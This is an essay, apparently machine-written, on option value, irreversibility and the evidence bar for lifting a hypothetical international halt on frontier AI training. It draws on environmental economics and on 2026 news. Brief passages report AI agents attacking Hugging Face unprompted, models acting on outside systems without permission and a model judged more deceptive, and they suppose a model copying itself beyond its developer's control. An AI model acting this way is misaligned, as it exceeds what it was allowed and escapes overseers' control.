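# Option value, irreversibility and the bar for resuming frontier AI training

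## The choice between resuming training and prolonging a halt

Frontier training is the training of AI models at or beyond the highest level of capability reached so far. A company trains such a model by running huge quantities of data through thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers (its weights) until it performs well. A halt on frontier training would be an agreement between states to stop it until they decide to lift the halt. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling for an immediate pause in the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4", according to ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development*. GPT-4 was OpenAI's best model at the time, but developers passed that level long ago. Because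 a limit tied to a named model goes out of date, a later halt has to set its limit at the level the best existing model has reached.

Suppose such a halt is in force and an international body must decide whether to allow resumption by lifting it, wholly or in part. One argument for setting a high bar is that resuming is harder to undo than waiting. The body could still resume a year later if it waited, but it might be unable to reverse the effects of resuming too early. Economists have studied similar choices for half a century, usually about whether to develop wild land. In their terms, resuming means giving up an option.

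In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) divides a company's computing power among three uses: serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and research that makes them safer. A halt would stop capability research at the frontier, but companies could still sell access to their existing models, and safety researchers could still study them. Gan also separates the danger of advancing to a stronger model, whose properties nobody yet knows, from the danger of operating a given model, which adds up month by month. A halt removes the danger of advancing for as long as it lasts, but a long halt has risks of its own because the danger from existing models continues.

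### The position in late 2026

The vote is hypothetical, since at the end of November 2026 there is no public sign that governments have agreed to any international halt. The United States and China agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In November their leaders reached an understanding that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks includes it (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). Neither step restricts training. Britain hopes that the G20 will sign a compact on AI in November 2027, while President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails (WSOC-TV, 2026, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*). Companies have paused and restarted training on their own, and Anthropic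 has put off the first stage of training its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in which they wrote that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time". The blogger thezvi reprinted the text and counted 1,224 signatories in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories want the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for setting the pace of automated AI development (Fortune, 2026). They do not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. They turn to governments because no company can slow down alone without losing ground to its competitors,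 a dilemma described in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

The letter's signatories want the ability to slow down, which they believe the world lacks. A body overseeing a working halt already has that ability and might lose it by voting to resume, so the option at stake in its vote differs somewhat from the one in the letter.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued for slower progress at greater length in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. One reason was that AI systems have begun to speed up the building of their own successors (recursive self-improvement). The other was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He thinks a more capable swarm with the same faults could do catastrophic damage. His plan has three steps: independent evaluators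 working inside each company; common standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democracies; and then, as far as possible, coordination with authoritarian governments. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he agreed on the need to pace the frontier, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

Amodei does not support a halt. He writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and his sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". But he does support the idea that extra time can be worth a lot, which is one premise the argument for a high bar needs.

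### A vote that can fail many times

Nobody has designed the body that would vote on resuming training. It could be a conference of all the states that joined the halt, or a small council of the states with the most computing power, perhaps one that must first hear from technical assessors. Either way, if a motion to resume fails, the body can vote on it again months later, because the option to resume is still open. If the motion passes, companies will resume training, and within months there may be a new model, with weights that thieves can copy and methods that rivals can imitate. The body could then vote to restore the halt, but that would not undo the model's creation.

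Repeated votes on whether to lift a halt raise the chance of lifting it by mistake, because supporters of resumption need to win only once. Suppose that training is unsafe and that each vote has a one-in-ten chance of wrongly lifting the halt. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of ten votes goes wrong is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. The true figure would probably be lower, since much the same delegates would be looking at much the same evidence each time, and their errors would not be independent.

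### Two meanings of a high bar

People who ask for a high bar may mean a high *evidence bar* or a high *voting threshold*. The evidence bar is how probable it must be that training is safe before resuming now is better than waiting. The voting threshold is the share of votes needed to lift the halt. Any threshold above one half is a supermajority.

The evidence bar for resuming training and the voting threshold can vary independently. A body could decide by simple majority while every member refuses to vote yes without being 99 percent sure that training is safe. It could also require three quarters of the votes while each member votes yes as soon as safety looks slightly more likely than not.

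The difference matters when the evidence is poor, as it is now. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, wrote in November that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. That would be enough for delegates who require strong evidence of safety before training resumes to vote against resumption for now, but it would not settle the question for delegates who think opponents of training must first prove it dangerous. A supermajority rule does not specify which standard delegates should use.

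Existing proposals tend not to separate the strength of evidence required from the agreement required. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute introduced another open letter, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The AI Safety Newsletter reported more than 50,000 signatories. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable, and strong public buy-in. Scientific consensus depends both on the evidence and on how many scientists agree. Public buy-in is a form of consent, which the public could give on weak evidence or withhold despite strong evidence. The letter specifies neither a required probability nor a required share of votes.

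Whether an argument for a high evidence bar also supports a supermajority rule depends on how votes relate to evidence. If all the delegates rely on the same flawed safety test, agreement among three quarters of them is hardly better evidence than agreement among half. If some delegates vote on commercial or military interest, a supermajority rule lets a minority block resumption for reasons unrelated to safety.

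A demanding threshold for agreement also protects whatever rule is already in place. The UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has 128 member states and works by consensus. In November 2026, nearly 100 nations pushed for the swift adoption of a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, but opposition from the United States, Russia, Israel and others prevented it, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Because these weapons are permitted by default, the consensus rule helps to keep them legal. Under a halt, frontier training would be banned by default, so the same rule would let one state keep the ban in place against the wishes of all the others.

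### The argument from irreversibility

The case for a high evidence bar needs four premises.

1. *Asymmetry.* Resumption is harder to undo than one more period of delay.
2. *Learning.* While the halt lasts, the body will receive new information about whether training is safe.
3. *Relevance.* Some of that information could change what the body ought to decide.
4. *Cost.* The wait does not cost more than it is worth.

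If all four are true, the body should keep the halt for now, even in some cases where resuming would be better than never resuming.

Asymmetry is the claim that resuming training is harder to reverse than prolonging a halt. This is a matter of degree, because an act counts as irreversible here if undoing it later would be impossible or would involve great difficulty or loss. Without some asymmetry the argument has no force, since a body that could reverse resumption easily and without loss would resume, watch what happened and stop at the first bad sign. Delay also causes some permanent losses. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years; if he is right, some of the people who die during a year of delay would otherwise have lived. Asymmetry is compatible with such losses, because after a year of delay it is still possible to choose between resuming and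 waiting, and after resumption it may not be.

Amodei's view is useful evidence on Learning, though he has an interest in the outcome because his company sells the models in question. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to act as agents or to deceive anyone, so studying them would have revealed little about the dangers of stronger ones. He thinks today's models are a rich source of insight, and he expects that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment (getting models to pursue the goals their developers intend). Gan's numerical scenario shows how demanding that condition could be. Its final model is about 57 times more dangerous than a limit of roughly 1 percent risk of catastrophe per month would allow. A company that put all its computing power into safety research would halve the danger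 every 2.9 months and reach the limit in 17.2 months. If safety research were half as productive, the same work would take almost three years. Nobody has measured which rate is closer to the truth, and Gan's comes from the judgments of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project.

These figures concern a different benefit from the one in the argument. Research during a halt can make later training safer, and it can also show how safe training is. A body that had to fix the resumption date today and could never revise it would still get the first benefit, because a later date would mean better protection. Option value is the gain from deciding after the research has shown how safe training is.

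That gain depends on Relevance, as a small example shows. Suppose unsafe training would be nine times as bad as safe training would be good. Resuming now then has an expected value of zero when the probability of safety is 0.9. A body that had to decide now or never should resume at any probability above this *break-even probability*. Suppose its members put the probability of safety at 0.95. If a year of research will move it to 0.97 or 0.93, with equal chances, they will resume in either case, so the research gives them no reason to wait. If the year will instead move it to 0.98 with five chances in six, or to 0.80 with one chance in six, the average is still 0.95, but the members have a one-in-six chance of learning in time that they should refuse. A now-or-never calculation leaves out the value of learning this.

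The Cost premise concerns whether the discovery is worth a year's delay. That delay would postpone benefits and prolong the danger from existing models. It could also let somebody outside the halt, or cheating on it, catch up. Gan cites an AI Futures Project estimate that a rival would need about a year to draw level if the leader stopped. A halt that also binds the rival reduces this risk, but only to the extent that the rival complies.

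When the premises hold, then, the evidence bar lies above the break-even probability. How far above depends on the numbers.

### The reply from institutional inertia

The main reply is aimed at Asymmetry. The argument compares resumption with one more year of halt, but critics can answer that nobody can really choose just one more year, because a halt stays in force until somebody lifts it and rules tend to outlive the reasons for them. This institutional inertia might have several sources here. The agency that enforces the halt will have staff whose jobs depend on it. Companies will lose the people who knew how to train frontier models. A delegate who votes for resumption risks the blame for a disaster, whereas hardly anyone blames a delegate for a medicine that was never developed. If these pressures are strong, a body that refuses to resume this year becomes more likely to refuse next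 year on the same evidence, which makes prolonging the halt hard to undo as well.

The reply holds even if the halt eventually ends. Suppose the evidence has become good enough to justify resuming, but inertia leaves each yearly vote with only a one-in-ten chance of success. Lifting the halt will then take ten votes on average. A body that thought it was choosing one year of delay may have chosen closer to a decade, and it should have counted that decade under Cost. A supermajority rule makes this worse because it lowers the chance that any given vote succeeds. Someone who accepts the irreversibility argument for a high evidence bar could therefore oppose a high voting threshold on the same grounds.

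Defenders of the argument reply that inertia depends largely on how states write the rules, and that states could, for instance, give the halt an expiry date, whereas no rule will make a trained model disappear. That seems right, but a halt with an expiry date may lapse while the evidence is still bad. The company pauses of 2026 are little help in judging how strong inertia would be, since a company with competitors has strong reasons to restart and a treaty body may have none. If both resumption and a halt are hard to undo, Asymmetry can still be true, but showing this requires comparing two large and uncertain losses, rather than just pointing out that resumption is irreversible.

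## How to calculate the value of waiting

The mathematics of the irreversibility argument goes back to two papers from 1974. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, addressed a complaint that studies of pollution treated uncertain damage as if its size were known. They showed that uncertainty can lower the net benefit of an activity with environmental costs, so that restricting the activity makes sense. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace every uncertain quantity with its expected value (the average of its possible values, weighted by their probabilities) make irreversible decisions too often.

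Henry's result holds even for risk-neutral planners, who care only about a gamble's expected value and not about how widely its outcomes vary, so the case for waiting doesn't depend on risk aversion.

### Two periods and one irreversible choice

*Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) restates the 1974 model in simpler notation. A planner decides how much of a tract of wild land to develop now and how much later. Development is permanent. The planner knows what the land will yield in the first period, but the second period's benefits depend on an unknown quantity θ, such as the medical value of a plant that grows there. Benefits are proportional to the area developed, so the best plan in each period is to develop everything or nothing.

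Fisher and Hanemann compare a planner who learns θ before the second period begins with one who learns nothing. They assume that the information comes from research and not from development itself. This may be less true of AI, where some facts may be learned only through training.

If the planner leaves the land alone in the first period, its total value in the two cases is:

- with learning: B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}]
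- without learning: B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}

Here B₁(0) is the first-period benefit of undeveloped land, B₂(0, θ) and B₂(1, θ) are the second-period benefits of undeveloped and developed land, E is the expected value, and max is the larger of two numbers. A planner who will learn θ can choose the better use of the land for each possible finding. A planner who won't learn θ has to choose one use based on its average benefit across all possible findings. By Jensen's inequality, the first planner's expected benefit is at least as high as the second's, so learning can raise the value of leaving the land undeveloped but can't lower it.

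News has no value to a planner who develops at once, since that planner has no choice left to make. It therefore adds value only to waiting, and a planner who expects news will develop immediately in no more cases than one who expects none. People seem to grasp this without the algebra. Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, report that their subjects' choices strongly supported Henry's result, though laboratory choices are weak evidence of how delegates to an international body would choose.

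Option value, as analysed by Hanemann (1989) in *Information and the concept of option value*, is the value of waiting with information minus the value of waiting without it. Economists usually call it quasi-option value to distinguish it from other things called option value.

Option value can matter even when development looks much more valuable than preservation. Fisher and Hanemann illustrate this with a wild relative of corn that grows in the mountains of western Mexico and, unlike farmed corn, comes up every year without replanting. Their figures are partly invented. They give preservation only a one-in-four chance of bringing any benefit, and the expected future benefits are $3.111 billion from developing the land and $0.763 billion from preserving it. The option value is still $328 million. Developing now is right only if its immediate benefits exceed those of preservation by more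 than that amount, whereas a planner who ignored the possibility of learning more later would develop for any immediate advantage.

### The vote on resumption as an example

The vote on a halt has the same structure. Suppose never resuming frontier training is worth 0, and resuming now is worth +100 if training is safe and −200 if it is unsafe. Let p be the probability that training is safe. If the voting body waits one period, it learns whether training is safe, but the gain from safe training falls to 90 because the benefits come later. The loss from unsafe training is 200 whenever it happens.

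These numbers are invented, and many people would put the loss far higher. The units can be money, lives or a delegate's overall judgment of how good or bad each outcome would be. If they are overall judgment, the −200 already includes any special dread the delegate has of catastrophe, so adding a further margin for caution would count that dread twice.

At p = 0.8 the sums are short:

- Resuming now is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200 = 40.
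- Waiting and then resuming without having learned anything is worth 0.8 × 90 − 0.2 × 200 = 32.
- Waiting and learning is worth 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 0 = 72, because the body resumes only if training turns out to be safe.

A body that had to decide now or never should resume, since 40 is more than 0. If it can wait and learn, it should wait, since 72 is more than 40. Waiting without learning anything would lose 8. Waiting is worthwhile only because there is a one-in-five chance that the news is bad and the body refuses in time.

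Quasi-option value is 72 − 32 = 40. It measures what learning is worth to a body that has already decided to wait.

*Real option value*, by contrast, is how much the freedom to wait is worth compared with having to decide now or never. The concept comes from finance, and Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) made it widely known. It equals the value of the best choice when waiting is allowed minus the value of the best now-or-never choice. Here, the best choice is worth 72 with the freedom to wait and 40 without it, so the real option value is 32.

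The two option values differ by 8, the expected cost of delay given an 80 percent chance of losing 10. Real option value includes this cost, but quasi-option value does not, because both of the values it compares already assume a delay.

The figures 40 and 32 each appear twice in these sums, but only because of the choice of p. At other probabilities they come apart:

| Probability that training is safe | Resume now | Wait, learn nothing | Wait and learn | Quasi-option value | Real option value |
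|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −20 | 0 | 54 | 54 | 54 |
| 0.70 | 10 | 3 | 63 | 60 | 53 |
| 0.80 | 40 | 32 | 72 | 40 | 32 |
| 0.90 | 70 | 61 | 81 | 20 | 11 |
| 0.95 | 85 | 75.5 | 85.5 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 0.98 | 94 | 84.2 | 88.2 | 4 | 0 |

At p = 0.6, a body that learned nothing would never resume, so that entry is 0. Waiting is still worth 54 because the news may be good. The same calculation therefore favors waiting over resuming at p = 0.8 and over a permanent ban at p = 0.6.

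### Using the right option value

The last row of the table shows the most common mistake, which is to treat a positive quasi-option value as a reason in itself to wait. At p = 0.98 quasi-option value is positive, but the body should resume now, because resuming is worth 94 and waiting is worth 88.2. Learning would still have some value to a body that had waited, but less than the value lost through the delay.

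Fisher and Hanemann (1985) wrote *Quasi-Option Value* to clear up the confusion between quasi-option value, which is never negative, and the net benefit of preservation, which can be. They accused another economist, A. M. Freeman, of mixing up the two. Arrow and Fisher had not made this mistake. In a passage the note quotes, they wrote that if an action is irreversible, that "does not mean that it should not be undertaken". Irreversibility reduces the benefits, which one then weighs against the costs in the usual way.

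The note also explains how to use quasi-option value correctly, by treating it as a tax on the irreversible act. Suppose a delegate compares resuming now with waiting and learning nothing. At p = 0.8, resuming is worth 40 and waiting 32, so the delegate wants to resume. Subtracting a tax of 40 reduces the value of resuming to 0, so waiting is better. At p = 0.98 the tax is 4, and resuming is still better, at 90 after the tax against 84.2 for waiting. With the tax, the delegate makes the right decision in both cases.

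Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, sets out the decision rules for both concepts. If the real option value is positive, the decision-maker should wait; if it is zero, they should decide as though the choice were now or never. The rule for quasi-option value also requires what Traeger calls the *simple option value*, which is the value of being free to resume later even if no information arrives. At p = 0.8 it is 32. Resuming now is right only if its now-or-never value exceeds the sum of the quasi-option value and the simple option value. Here the now-or-never value is 40 and the sum is 72, so waiting is better by 32. A delegate who left out the simple option value would compare 40 with 40 and wrongly conclude that resuming now was as good as waiting.

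Traeger thinks real option value is the simpler guide to what to do, but that quasi-option value and simple option value together better show what one gains and loses by waiting. That seems right for a body that has to defend its vote. Critics can examine little if the body says only that waiting is better by 32, but if it says that it expects to gain 40 from learning and lose 8 from delay, they can ask where the 40 comes from.

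The same term can also mean different things in different papers. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a handbook on cost-benefit analysis, eventually defines its subject as the value of waiting minus the value of the better now-or-never choice. In the example this is 32, so the chapter's "quasi-option value" is what Traeger would call the Dixit-Pindyck option value. Using a figure calculated this way as Fisher and Hanemann's tax would make the tax too low.

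Double counting is another risk. A delegate who has calculated that waiting and learning is worth 72 might add 40 for "option value", which the 72 already includes. The OECD chapter quotes Freeman as saying that someone who has already found the best sequence of decisions does not need to calculate quasi-option value. Quasi-option value is a correction for calculations that leave out learning. Fisher and Hanemann disagree with Freeman on much else but agree with him on this.

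Economists have seldom measured how large the correction is in practice. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but quasi-option value mattered much less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. In another study, 158 people stated what they would pay for cleaner water in an Iowa lake. The cost they attached to committing now, instead of spending another year learning, was more than 75 percent of their average willingness to pay. Because these results differ so much, a body considering a halt would have to work out its own allowance for option value rather than borrow a standard one from environmental economics.

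### From the value of waiting to the evidence bar

Resuming now is worth 100p − 200(1 − p), or 300p − 200, which breaks even at p = 2/3, or 66.7 percent. Waiting and learning is worth 90p. Resuming now is better than waiting only if 300p − 200 is more than 90p, so p must be more than 200/210, or 95.2 percent. The possibility of learning therefore raises the probability required to resume by 28.5 percentage points.

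The reason becomes clearer if we ask what waiting gains and loses. If training is unsafe, waiting avoids a loss of 200. If it is safe, waiting costs 10. The body should therefore resume now only when the odds that training is safe are better than 200 to 10, or 20 to 1. More generally, let G be the gain from safe training, L the loss from unsafe training, and c the amount by which one period's delay reduces the gain. Then:

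- break-even probability = L / (L + G)
- evidence bar = L / (L + c)

In the formula for the bar, the cost of delay replaces the whole gain from AI. If that cost is small compared with the gain, the bar will be far above break-even. In the earlier illustration, the loss was nine times the gain and break-even was 90 percent. If the cost of one period's delay is a tenth of the gain, the bar is 98.9 percent.

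The total benefit of AI therefore has no direct effect on the bar. Suppose safe training were worth 1,000 instead of 100, while a period's delay still meant a loss of 10. Break-even would fall to 16.7 percent, but the bar would stay at 95.2 percent. The diseases that AI may one day cure are a reason not to keep the halt for ever. To lower the bar for resuming now, advocates of resumption need to show how much we would lose by waiting another period.

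The loss from delay may well grow with the benefit. If delay always loses a tenth of the gain, then raising the gain to 1,000 raises the loss to 100, and the bar falls to 66.7 percent. If Amodei is right about medicine, the deaths during a delay are part of that loss. One of the main questions that supporters and opponents of a halt would have to settle is whether delay only postpones most of AI's benefits or destroys a good part of them.

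Once the harm is already large, increasing it further has little effect on the bar. Doubling the loss from 200 to 400 raises break-even from 66.7 to 80 percent, but raises the bar only from 95.2 to 97.6 percent. Doubling the cost of delay from 10 to 20 has a larger effect, lowering the bar from 95.2 to 90.9 percent.

The figure of 95.2 percent also depends on the assumption that one period of waiting reveals the whole truth, which no research programme is likely to achieve. If the body learned nothing, the bar would stay at the break-even level of 66.7 percent, because waiting would only shrink the gain. If it learned something but not everything, the bar would be between 66.7 and 95.2 percent. The example also leaves out any downside of waiting other than the smaller gain, and it treats prolonging the halt as perfectly easy to undo.

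### When news arrives continuously

A company thinking of building a factory learns over time, rather than all on a single date. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, notes that with most investment spending, the company cannot get its money back but can put off the decision while it learns more about prices, costs and the market. The rule in Dixit and Pindyck's book applies to decisions of this kind.

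In the basic version of their model, a company can pay a fixed cost I at any time to obtain a project currently worth V. This value moves up and down at random, in small steps. Its *volatility*, σ, is the typical size of these movements over a year, as a proportion of V. Its *drift* is its average growth rate. The company discounts future money at a rate r, so later profits count for less.

The best strategy is to pick a trigger value V* and invest as soon as V reaches it. The company's profit will then be V* − I. A higher trigger means a larger profit, but also a longer wait and a greater chance that the moment never comes. With no drift, one unit of money payable when V first reaches the trigger is worth (V/V*)ᵇ today, where

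b = ½ + √(¼ + 2r/σ²).

The company should choose the V* that makes (V* − I)(V/V*)ᵇ as large as possible. Differentiating with respect to V* and setting the result to zero gives the investment rule:

V* = b/(b − 1) × I.

With a discount rate of 4 percent and a volatility of 20 percent, b and the multiple b/(b − 1) are both 2, so the company should not invest until the project is worth twice what it costs. At 40 percent volatility, b falls to about 1.37 and the multiple rises to about 3.7. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the company would invest whenever the project is worth more than it costs (V > I).

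Suppose the project costs 100, is worth 150 today and has a volatility of 20 percent. Investing now brings a profit of 50. If the company waits until the value reaches 200, its profit will be 100. Multiplying that by (150/200)², or 0.5625, allows for the delay and the chance that the value never reaches 200. Waiting is therefore worth about 56, more than the 50 from investing now, so the company should wait. Higher volatility makes waiting more attractive because the company gains from upward swings and can avoid the downward ones by not investing.

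The two-period example sets a much higher bar for frontier training than these multiples would, since they would require expected benefits only two or four times as large as expected harms. At the example's bar of 95.2 percent, the expected gain from resuming now is 95.2 and the expected loss is 9.5, a ratio of ten to one. The ratio there always equals G/c, the whole gain divided by the loss from one period's delay. The two models give different multiples largely because information arrives differently. Dixit and Pindyck's company learns gradually and never finishes learning, whereas the body in the example waits once, loses 10 at most, and then knows for certain.

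Neither pattern fits training exactly, but smoothly arriving news fits a sudden catastrophe especially badly. A factory owner can watch the factory's value fall step by step, whereas a dangerous model might perform well in every test until the day it causes a disaster. A rule to act when a steadily moving quantity crosses a line offers the body no protection if that quantity can jump.

Volatility is also harder to estimate for frontier training than for an oil field. A company can estimate an oil field's volatility from past oil prices, but nobody trades the safety of frontier training. A body that used the record of past incidents instead would measure only the dangers that had already appeared. After a few quiet years, its estimate might drop to 10 percent. The multiple would then be about 1.4, close to the ordinary rule, even though the quiet years might be very little evidence about a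 stronger model. The company in the model can also lose no more than it spent building the factory, whereas a catastrophe can destroy far more than anybody spent on training.

The continuous-time rule shows that the value of waiting can be large even when a project is already profitable, but it is a poor source of numbers for the vote on resumption.

### When better information favours acting now

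In the example, a better prospect of learning always strengthens the case for waiting, but this isn't true of all irreversible decisions. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, found that the effect depends on how the advantage of acting now over waiting varies with the beliefs that the decision-maker will hold in the second period. If a graph of this advantage against those beliefs is concave, meaning that it bends downwards, better information favours waiting. If it bends upwards, better information favours acting now. If it does neither throughout, the answer depends on the details.

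The example meets the condition for waiting. If the body expects to learn nothing, it will still put the probability of safety at 0.8 next period, and resuming now beats waiting by 8. Suppose instead that it will learn the truth. With probability 0.8 it will find that training is safe, in which case resuming now would have been better by 10. With probability 0.2 it will find that training is unsafe, in which case resuming now would have been worse by 200. On average, resuming now is worse by 32. Learning the truth moves the body's belief to either 0 or 1 but leaves the average at 0.8, and because the graph bends downwards, this lowers the average advantage of resuming now.

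The example gives such a clean result because the body must choose between all and nothing. Fisher and Hanemann prove their result only for all-or-nothing choices, and Hanemann notes that some of his own conclusions need changing when development can take any level in between. Allowing intermediate levels becomes a serious difficulty when the harm builds up over time.

In *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (2000), Gollier, Jullien and Treich study people who consume a good that may prove toxic. The damage depends on their total consumption, and they will learn more from research about how toxic the good is before they decide how much to consume in the second period. The prospect of this research can raise or lower their consumption now, because it has two opposing effects. They expect to make better decisions later, so they worry less about the future and consume more now. But their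 later exposure will depend on the research results, which makes the future more variable and gives them a reason to consume less now.

Which effect is stronger depends on their preferences. Let v be the utility a person gets from a given amount of consumption. *Risk aversion*, −v″/v′, measures how strongly people dislike a gamble. *Prudence*, −v‴/v″, measures how much more they save when their future becomes riskier. Gollier and colleagues show that, when the risk is small or the damage can take only two values, better information reduces consumption now only if prudence is at least twice risk aversion.

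That is a demanding condition. In a standard family of utility functions, risk aversion at consumption x is γ/x and prudence is (γ + 1)/x, where γ is relative risk aversion. Prudence is then at least twice risk aversion only if γ is 1 or less. Published estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100, according to Gollier and colleagues, and a value of around 30 would be needed to explain why shares have returned so much more than safe bonds. If γ is above 1, the prospect of better information is a reason to consume *more* of the suspect good now.

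Gollier and colleagues then add irreversibility to the model by making it impossible to remove the toxic stock faster than it decays naturally. This always gives people an extra reason for restraint, as Arrow, Fisher and Henry would have predicted, but it isn't always strong enough to make better information reduce consumption. In one simulation, with γ at 0.5, moving from no information to the best information considered cut present consumption from 10 to 4 when people could remove the stock, and to less than 2 when they could not. With γ at 2, irreversibility pushed consumption down while the effect already in the model pushed it up. Somewhat better information slightly reduced consumption at one point, but still better information increased it.

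*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* is more optimistic. It argues that the effect holds more widely than economists generally recognise, and that Epstein's condition covers more problems than earlier work suggested. But it also finds failures when people are very unwilling to move consumption from one period to another, that is, when γ is high in the family of utility functions just described.

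For the halt, the effect of expected learning therefore depends on what the body is voting on. If the vote is on whether to resume, and resuming is permanent, the simple result applies, and a better prospect of learning can only raise the bar. If the body instead sets a yearly quota of frontier training, and the danger grows with the total amount of training done, the case is closer to the toxic good. Delegates who expect a decisive safety result next year might then have reason to allow more training this year, because they could cut the quota sharply if the result was bad. This reasoning holds only if the danger builds up slowly enough for a later cut to help.

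## How hard resumed training is to undo

A body that lifts a halt and regrets it can order companies to stop training again. How hard resumption is to undo depends on what would remain after they stopped.

Economists who model AI make very different assumptions about how reversible it is. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) let a company raise the level of a technology or hold it steady, but never lower it. A regulator can stop further growth at any time, but a technology that turns out to be harmful goes on causing damage at the level it has already reached. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of when businesses should adopt AI, deployment is irreversible only because a business can't recover the cost of installing the system, though it could still switch the system off.

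Resuming training could be strictly irreversible, if no later decision can repair the harm, or irreversible only because of sunk costs, which a decision-making body can estimate in advance.

Resumption also involves several separate steps. A company trains a model and uses it internally. It may then release the model, and it may publish the methods behind it. How much a later stop can undo depends on how many of these steps the company has completed.

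### Training a model and using it internally

Training by itself is the easiest step to undo. A company can stop a run at any point and, if it knows where every copy of the weights is, delete them all. The money it spent on the run is a sunk cost.

One successful theft of the weights can make a model permanent, even if the company never meant anyone outside to have it. The thief takes a copy and leaves the original in place, so the company may not notice. Deleting the company's own file does nothing to the stolen copy, and if police recover that copy, they can't know whether the thief has others.

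The other way training could become strictly irreversible is through a permanent loss of human control over AI, which is the catastrophe in Gan's model. If a model copied itself to computers outside the company and kept running there, an order to stop training would not stop it. This could happen before any release. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* recounts that in 2026, models in training or under test acted on outside systems without permission. A ban on releasing models would not have prevented those incidents.

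Using a new model internally leaves more behind than training it does. A company that has used the model in its own research and then deletes it still has the research results and staff who know which methods worked. It could probably train an equally capable model faster the second time.

Growing computing power makes a restart easier still. In Gan's scenario, a company's computing power quadruples every year, so a company that starts a year late can follow the same path of development with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. Gan focuses on the rest, which becomes free for safety research. But a company that wanted to break a renewed halt would also benefit, because it could hide the forbidden work in a smaller share of its chips. Computing power can also grow during a halt, though, so this is a weakness of any long halt, and only the extra know-how counts against resumption.

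A renewed halt would also leave companies operating a stronger model than they had before. By Gan's arithmetic, even a 1 percent monthly risk of catastrophe from operating it would add up to about 11 percent over a year. To return to the earlier level of danger, the body would have to make companies withdraw the new model as well as stop training the next one.

### Releasing the model

Companies can keep a model's weights private and let customers use it through an interface (a closed model), or publish the weights for anyone to download (an open-weight model). A company can withdraw a closed model by switching off access. It can also watch for misuse, ban users and repair safeguards when someone finds a way round them. With an open-weight release, these options are "lost permanently", according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which Britain's AI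 Security Institute published in July 2026. Users can remove the safeguards and run copies on private machines that nobody monitors.

Publishing a model's weights is strictly irreversible, so a body trying to undo a harmful resumption could not withdraw them. The same permanence benefits users, because the developer can't alter or discontinue the model they have.

A company that keeps its weights private gains only limited time, because other developers may soon publish something comparable. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared the best open-weight and closed models using an index that combines many measures of capability. Open-weight models had trailed by four months on average since January. The gap in scores was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated a lag of three months, so the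 lag has not obviously been shrinking.

AISI found a somewhat longer lag in cyber attacks. It tested models on 70 short tasks in skills such as finding software flaws, and on longer attacks against simulated networks. One of the longer attacks has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. On the longer attacks, it matched a closed model released just under seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months.

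The newer figure of four to seven months doesn't show how fast the most dangerous abilities spread. AISI gives less weight to the longer attacks, because it has only a few of them, and its simulated networks have no active defenders. It also warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jump in cyber ability that two closed models made in April 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the organisation's findings, gives a cyber lag of six to seven months for Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 as of October. Epoch uses a different measure, so the higher figure doesn't necessarily mean the gap has widened again.

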